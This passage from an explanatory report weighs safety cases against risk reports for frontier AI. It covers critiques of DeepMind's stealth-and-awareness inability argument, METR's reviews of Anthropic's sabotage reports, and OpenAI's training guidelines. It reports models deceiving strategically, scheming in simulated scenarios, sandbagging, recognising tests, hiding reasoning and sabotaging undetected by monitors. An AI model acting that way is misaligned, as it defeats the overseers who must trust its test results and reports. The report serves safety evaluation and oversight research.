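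For these reasons, Barrett and colleagues recommend replacing the "or" in the argument with "and", so that a developer must show that a model lacks both abilities. The 2025 models would still have met this standard, but the imaginary model that passed five stealth tests and eight awareness tests would not.

#### Whether severe harm requires stealth

The second counter-case challenges the comparison with employees. AI systems can work faster than people, share the same faults across many copies and produce more than anyone can review. The reviewers cite DeepMind's own hiring task as evidence that people are easy to manipulate, although they slightly misstate the result. They say models swayed decisions undetected in 35 to 56 percent of cases, but that range also includes human saboteurs and attempts that raised suspicion. The two Gemini models swayed decisions undetected in 43 to 45 percent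 of cases, which still supports the reviewers' point.

The reviewers' best-known counterexample, which involves no AI, is the faulty configuration update that the security company CrowdStrike released on 19 July 2024. It crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. The harmful change got through ordinary controls to a system with great reach, without anyone needing exceptional stealth. The reviewers also cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 2012 after deploying erroneous code, though that loss is below their own $1 billion limit.

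The force of the CrowdStrike example depends on which claim DeepMind is making. Its top-level claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", and the reviewers understood that DeepMind meant this broad wording. An accident on this scale is a direct counterexample to the idea that ordinary oversight prevents severe harm. Most of the paper, however, makes the narrower claim about harm through scheming. An accident does not show how often a saboteur could cause such damage on purpose, but it suggests that one could try by introducing a flaw that looks like an ordinary mistake. To keep the premise, DeepMind would need evidence about how well its oversight catches such flaws. Relying on that evidence would make the inability argument partly a control argument, an ambiguity the reviewers noticed on first reading.

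In the third counter-case, Barrett and colleagues argue that tests of a model are not enough without assurance about the organisation and processes around it. For instance, a score for one version does not automatically apply to the next update.

#### Whether the case informed a release

Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether DeepMind used the case in deciding to release Gemini 2.5 or meant it only as research. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case, but Google's September 2025 safety framework described its misalignment thresholds as exploratory and "intended for illustration only", and gave them no explicit criteria for accepting risk. The reviewers judged the case by the standards for a deployment decision. Some of their criticisms, such as the lack of a hazard log and risk targets, carry less weight if the paper was only research. Their objections about stealth and about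 how far the tests represent deployment apply in either case.

### Later Gemini models

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) gives scores of 3 out of 11 for awareness and 1 out of 4 for stealth. The four stealth tasks it discusses do not include the hiring task, which Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed. If the 80 percent limit still applied, a model would now have to pass all four stealth tasks to reach it.

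Google still attached no explicit risk acceptance criteria to these results, but it relied on them. Outside testers had found that Gemini 3 Pro showed a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google judged this very unlikely to cause severe harm in the real world because the model was not capable enough at stealth and situational awareness. So by late 2025 Google was using the inability result to interpret a worrying alignment result, which makes the reviewers' doubts about deployment more pressing.

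The awareness scores then rose quickly. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (February 2026) reports that the new model succeeded almost every time on three awareness tasks that no earlier model had solved consistently. At least two of these tasks require the model to change its own settings, the skill the reviewers thought the suite tested repeatedly. The model's results on other awareness tasks were inconsistent and its stealth was similar to Gemini 3 Pro's, so it stayed below the alert threshold.

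In April 2026, ten days before the date on the review, Google formally added these abilities to its framework. A model with enough of both now reaches a "tracked capability level", which triggers periodic assessments of misalignment risk, including from high-risk internal use. Google associates this level with significant but not severe harm, and it is below the critical levels that require a safety case. The assessments can also take account of a model's inclinations, which the 2025 suites did not measure. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports misbehaviour in about 2 to 3 percent of simulated scenarios, and up to 8 percent with a red-teaming auditor. It also reports more scheming-related reasoning in Gemini 3 models than in Gemini 2.5.

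Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) lists AI control, including monitoring and prevention, among its safeguards. Evidence that these measures work would support a control argument.

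## Whether safety cases are the right target for evaluators

The advice to design evaluations for safety cases assumes that companies will write such cases and act on them. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argued in January 2025 that companies would probably do neither at the most dangerous stage of AI development.

### Will companies make strong cases in time?

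The standard Greenblatt had in mind would require a company to show that its chance of causing an existential catastrophe over its lifetime was below about 0.25 percent. He gave companies less than a 20 percent chance of meeting a standard like this if, within four years, they built AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual work.

One of Greenblatt's reasons is security. The company would have to keep the most capable states from stealing the model even if they made the theft a top priority, and he thought no company was likely to manage that in four years. His other reason is scheming. He saw perhaps a 15 percent chance that the evidence would lower his own estimate of scheming to about 3 percent. Reaching 0.25 percent would then require a further twelvefold reduction. A control argument might provide a tenfold reduction, leaving 0.3 percent, but he saw about a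 40 percent chance that even this would be infeasible at an affordable cost.

Earlier AI systems could speed up the safety work. Greenblatt estimated that, on optimistic assumptions, they would add about six years' worth of research. But five of those years would come from systems capable enough to need safety cases of their own, since they might sabotage the research.

He also doubted that a company without a strong safety case would pause. The pause might have to last many years, and the company would lose its place at the frontier. He thought a relatively careful company often shouldn't pause, because it could use its AI to reduce the risks from others. He expected companies to carry on even if they believed they were imposing a 5 percent existential risk every year.

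These numbers are one person's judgement, and they depend heavily on the strict limit and the short deadline. Greenblatt thinks cases for a 5 percent risk are more viable, though they would probably need the same security. Narrower cases may already be feasible. Joshua Clymer, who led the work on the four kinds of argument, thinks companies can give high assurance against some kinds of misuse, because Anthropic's safeguards withstood thousands of hours of attacks by fairly skilled contractors. He does not expect such assurance against extinction-level threats from vastly superhuman AI within five years.

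eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. In September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which call for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation.

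*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes the review process. Once the training team has written its case, another team member writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk independently. The training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. Training also stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority safety alert in time.

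This is more than one would expect from Greenblatt's argument, but it doesn't refute him. OpenAI paused because of an incident, not because it had failed to make an argument, and the people with vetoes are its own executives. The dissent report also depends on staff feeling free to dissent. In their October letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that OpenAI had just fired them and that former colleagues were now afraid to speak openly. Wang had co-led the company's safety cases program, and Balesni was the lead author of the 2024 report on scheming. The letter is their side of a dispute. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, who would depend less on the company's goodwill than employees do.

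### What happens when a test shows danger

Greenblatt also worries that people are building tests that could support a safety case if the results were reassuring but wouldn't change anyone's actions if the results were alarming.

Some evidence suggests that companies often don't respond to bad results. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, Casper, Singh and colleagues (2026) reviewed 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and testing organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They identified 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of these (86 percent), they found no specific and proportionate response, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, that the company had publicly documented and attributed to the finding. They also documented effects on policy for 40 of a wider set of 211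 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

The 86 percent may include findings that companies acted on, because a company may fix a problem quietly or announce the fix without crediting whoever found it. Still, an outside evaluator usually can't tell a quiet fix from no fix.

A safety case can help here if it settles in advance what a bad result would mean. Google DeepMind's limits on stealth and awareness did this for its inability argument, although they didn't commit the company to any particular action. OpenAI's guidelines come closer to such a commitment, with a plan to pause all affected runs immediately if a new problem might invalidate the case. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic had never given even a rough idea of how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would be compatible with its model having dangerous goals. Before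 running the tests, an evaluator should ask for that rough idea and ask who will act on the results.

### Motivated reasoning

In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Greenblatt argues that writing a safety case would distort researchers' judgement by making it their job to argue that a model is safe. He thinks the effect is worse when the company would go ahead anyway, because there is then pressure to make the company look as good as possible.

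Clymer, by contrast, says that working on safety cases improved his understanding of how to reduce AI risks, and he expects most of their value to come from clearer thinking. For example, he considered a model that turns hostile too rarely for any test to catch. One hostile copy might then give all the other copies the argument that had persuaded it. He concluded that developers may need to use varied models whose faults don't coincide, and says he wouldn't be thinking about this if he hadn't been considering how to make a comprehensive safety case.

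Clymer and Greenblatt could both be right, because working out what a safety case would need is different from writing one for an employer that wants to release a product. Both rely only on experience and argument, and Clymer agrees with Greenblatt that risk reports are the better format for now.

A different format would not remove the pressure, however. Anthropic used a survey of 16 staff about Claude Opus 4.6 as part of the evidence for a risk report. METR points out that five of the 16 originally said the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or was likely to be able to soon. All five changed their answers after the company followed up. METR couldn't tell how much the follow-up had influenced them, but the people who got a second chance to reply were those who had given worrying answers. An evaluator who follows up on worrying answers should also follow up on reassuring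 ones.

A more general remedy is to assign someone to argue the other side, as in OpenAI's dissent report and the counter-cases in the outside review of DeepMind's argument.

### What safety engineers find missing

Safety engineers also complain that AI researchers borrowed the idea of a safety case without most of the method. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, write that an aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made decisions throughout its development that reduced the chance of harm. Tests such as firing birds at it are one step among many. In AI safety cases, they say, the argument is mostly that the developer tested the finished model and found nothing wrong. If AI safety cases leave out most of the method, the record of safety cases in other industries is no reason to adopt them for AI.

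Feakins and colleagues recommend several established tools. A hazard log is a running record of every known hazard, and each entry can be linked to the actions people must take on it. UK regulation also uses the principle of "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which requires a company to keep reducing a risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. They suggest that ALARP helps with existential risks, where the harm is so large that even a tiny probability seems intolerable, but it is not clear that it does. If the harm is treated as unlimited, no cost of reducing the risk is disproportionate, so somebody still has to decide how much risk to accept.

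Their more specific criticisms are easier to act on. They found that a claim about novel attacks in the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues rested directly on evidence, with no argument connecting them. They also want developers to consider safety before and during training, while the data or the design can still be changed. Evaluators would then need to test intermediate versions of a model and record the results in the log. OpenAI's guidelines partly support this because they apply to training runs as well as releases.

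Feakins and colleagues illustrate the fuller method with a safety case covering deceptive models and weapons of mass destruction. They built it from published research rather than a real system's records, so it is still unclear whether a developer could complete such a case. They also expect many of their field's quantitative methods to work poorly on systems as unpredictable as frontier AI.

Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood Research, questions whether safety engineering is the right model at all. The main difficulty in safety engineering is complexity. An aeroplane has a huge number of parts, but engineers understand them, and none of them is trying to crash the plane. But the AI risks that companies want to address involve an adversary, either a person misusing the model or the model itself. Shlegeris says that attempts to adapt safety cases to adversaries are quite experimental. A part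 that fails once in a thousand realistic trials will probably fail about that often in service, but evaluators can't make the same inference about a scheming model.

Evaluators can partly meet this objection by including an adversary in the tests, such as a red team that attacks a safeguard. Shlegeris concedes that a safety case could in theory avoid the problem by showing that the AI is not an adversary, but the case would still have to address human attackers.

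Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that safety cases work, even in older industries, although most practitioners consider them effective. Such evidence is difficult to collect for the risks involved. Buhl and colleagues also acknowledge the criticism that safety cases can create false assurance, because an adequate case is very hard to write and review. A well-organised case should therefore get no credit for its format, which mainly helps reviewers find weak steps.

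### Risk reports as an alternative

Greenblatt would rather have companies publish risk reports. Each report would compile all the significant evidence about current and near-future catastrophic risk at the company. It would cover safety incidents, whether the company kept its commitments, what employees think, and any risks that the evidence cannot rule out. It would not have to estimate the overall level of risk. Outsiders without a conflict of interest would review the report and check what the company had redacted.

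The main argument against using risk reports instead of safety cases is that it shifts the burden of proof away from developers. Companies can avoid looking for evidence of danger, and a report that contains no compelling evidence may be read as permission to proceed. If companies had to make a safety case, the same lack of evidence would count against them. Greenblatt agrees that the burden should be on developers, but he expects a focus on safety cases to produce bad ones, and he doubts that pointing out their flaws would stop companies from proceeding. He would let a company include a safety case in its risk report for others to criticise.

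Anthropic's first reports of this kind were closer to safety cases than to Greenblatt's proposal. In a pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the company considered nine ways a model's sabotage might contribute to a later catastrophe, such as by poisoning the training data of future models. It argued that the models were unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide their reasoning on such tasks, and were unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. It concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible.

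METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage was low. It graded each claim on its reasoning, on the information provided and on whether METR agreed with it. METR also had Anthropic complete a checklist of assumptions that the tests depended on. One was that training had not penalised the model for writing down thoughts about misbehaviour, since such a penalty could teach it to hide them. Anthropic first answered that this pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report. Tests of the model alone could easily have missed this. METR could interview only one employee to check the other answers before it published the review.

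In its March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6, METR again agreed that the risk was very low, but was uncertain about the claim that the model could not hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment. It thought the model could probably recognise many of the tests as artificial. It also said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That evidence is useful, but a company doesn't have it when deciding whether to release a model.

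These reviews were not fully independent. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the March review, although its check changed only the wording of one minor point. METR wants to limit such checks to redactions in future. It has also begun to write risk reports itself, starting with its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

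Anthropic's later reports contain more of what Greenblatt asked for. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the August 2026 report discloses that the company directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and that it had let unrestricted agents work unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. A company writing a safety case might omit such failures if they did not affect its claim.

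### What changes for the evaluator

Most of an evaluator's work is the same for a risk report as for a safety case. Poor elicitation, sandbagging and models that recognise tests weaken the evidence in either document. METR asked Anthropic for tests that put an upper limit on what a model can do, tests of its monitoring on models known to misbehave, and a set of alignment tests that nobody uses to improve the model. All three would strengthen a safety case too.

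Safety cases and risk reports call for different tests and different reporting. An evaluator working on a safety case chooses tests that bear on a particular claim. For a risk report, the best tests are the ones most likely to produce clear evidence of danger if there is any, and the evaluator also reports inconclusive results and the risks they leave open. Suppose a monitor catches 95 of 100 sabotage attempts. In a safety case, the evaluator would check whether the argument holds with a 5 percent miss rate. In a risk report, the evaluator would describe the five missed attempts and what they had in common, even if the rate was acceptable.

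Faults in the tests also belong in the report. Anthropic told METR privately that one of its sabotage tests had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 was probably less capable than the published score suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability to sabotage work but slightly more suspicious that the other experiments had undiscovered errors.

California's law is closer to the risk report. The Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they identify and manage catastrophic risks, and to review it every year. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) explains how the company's practices align with this law and with the EU's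 code of practice for general-purpose AI. SB 53 does not require developers to argue that their models are safe enough, so a full safety case remains voluntary in California.
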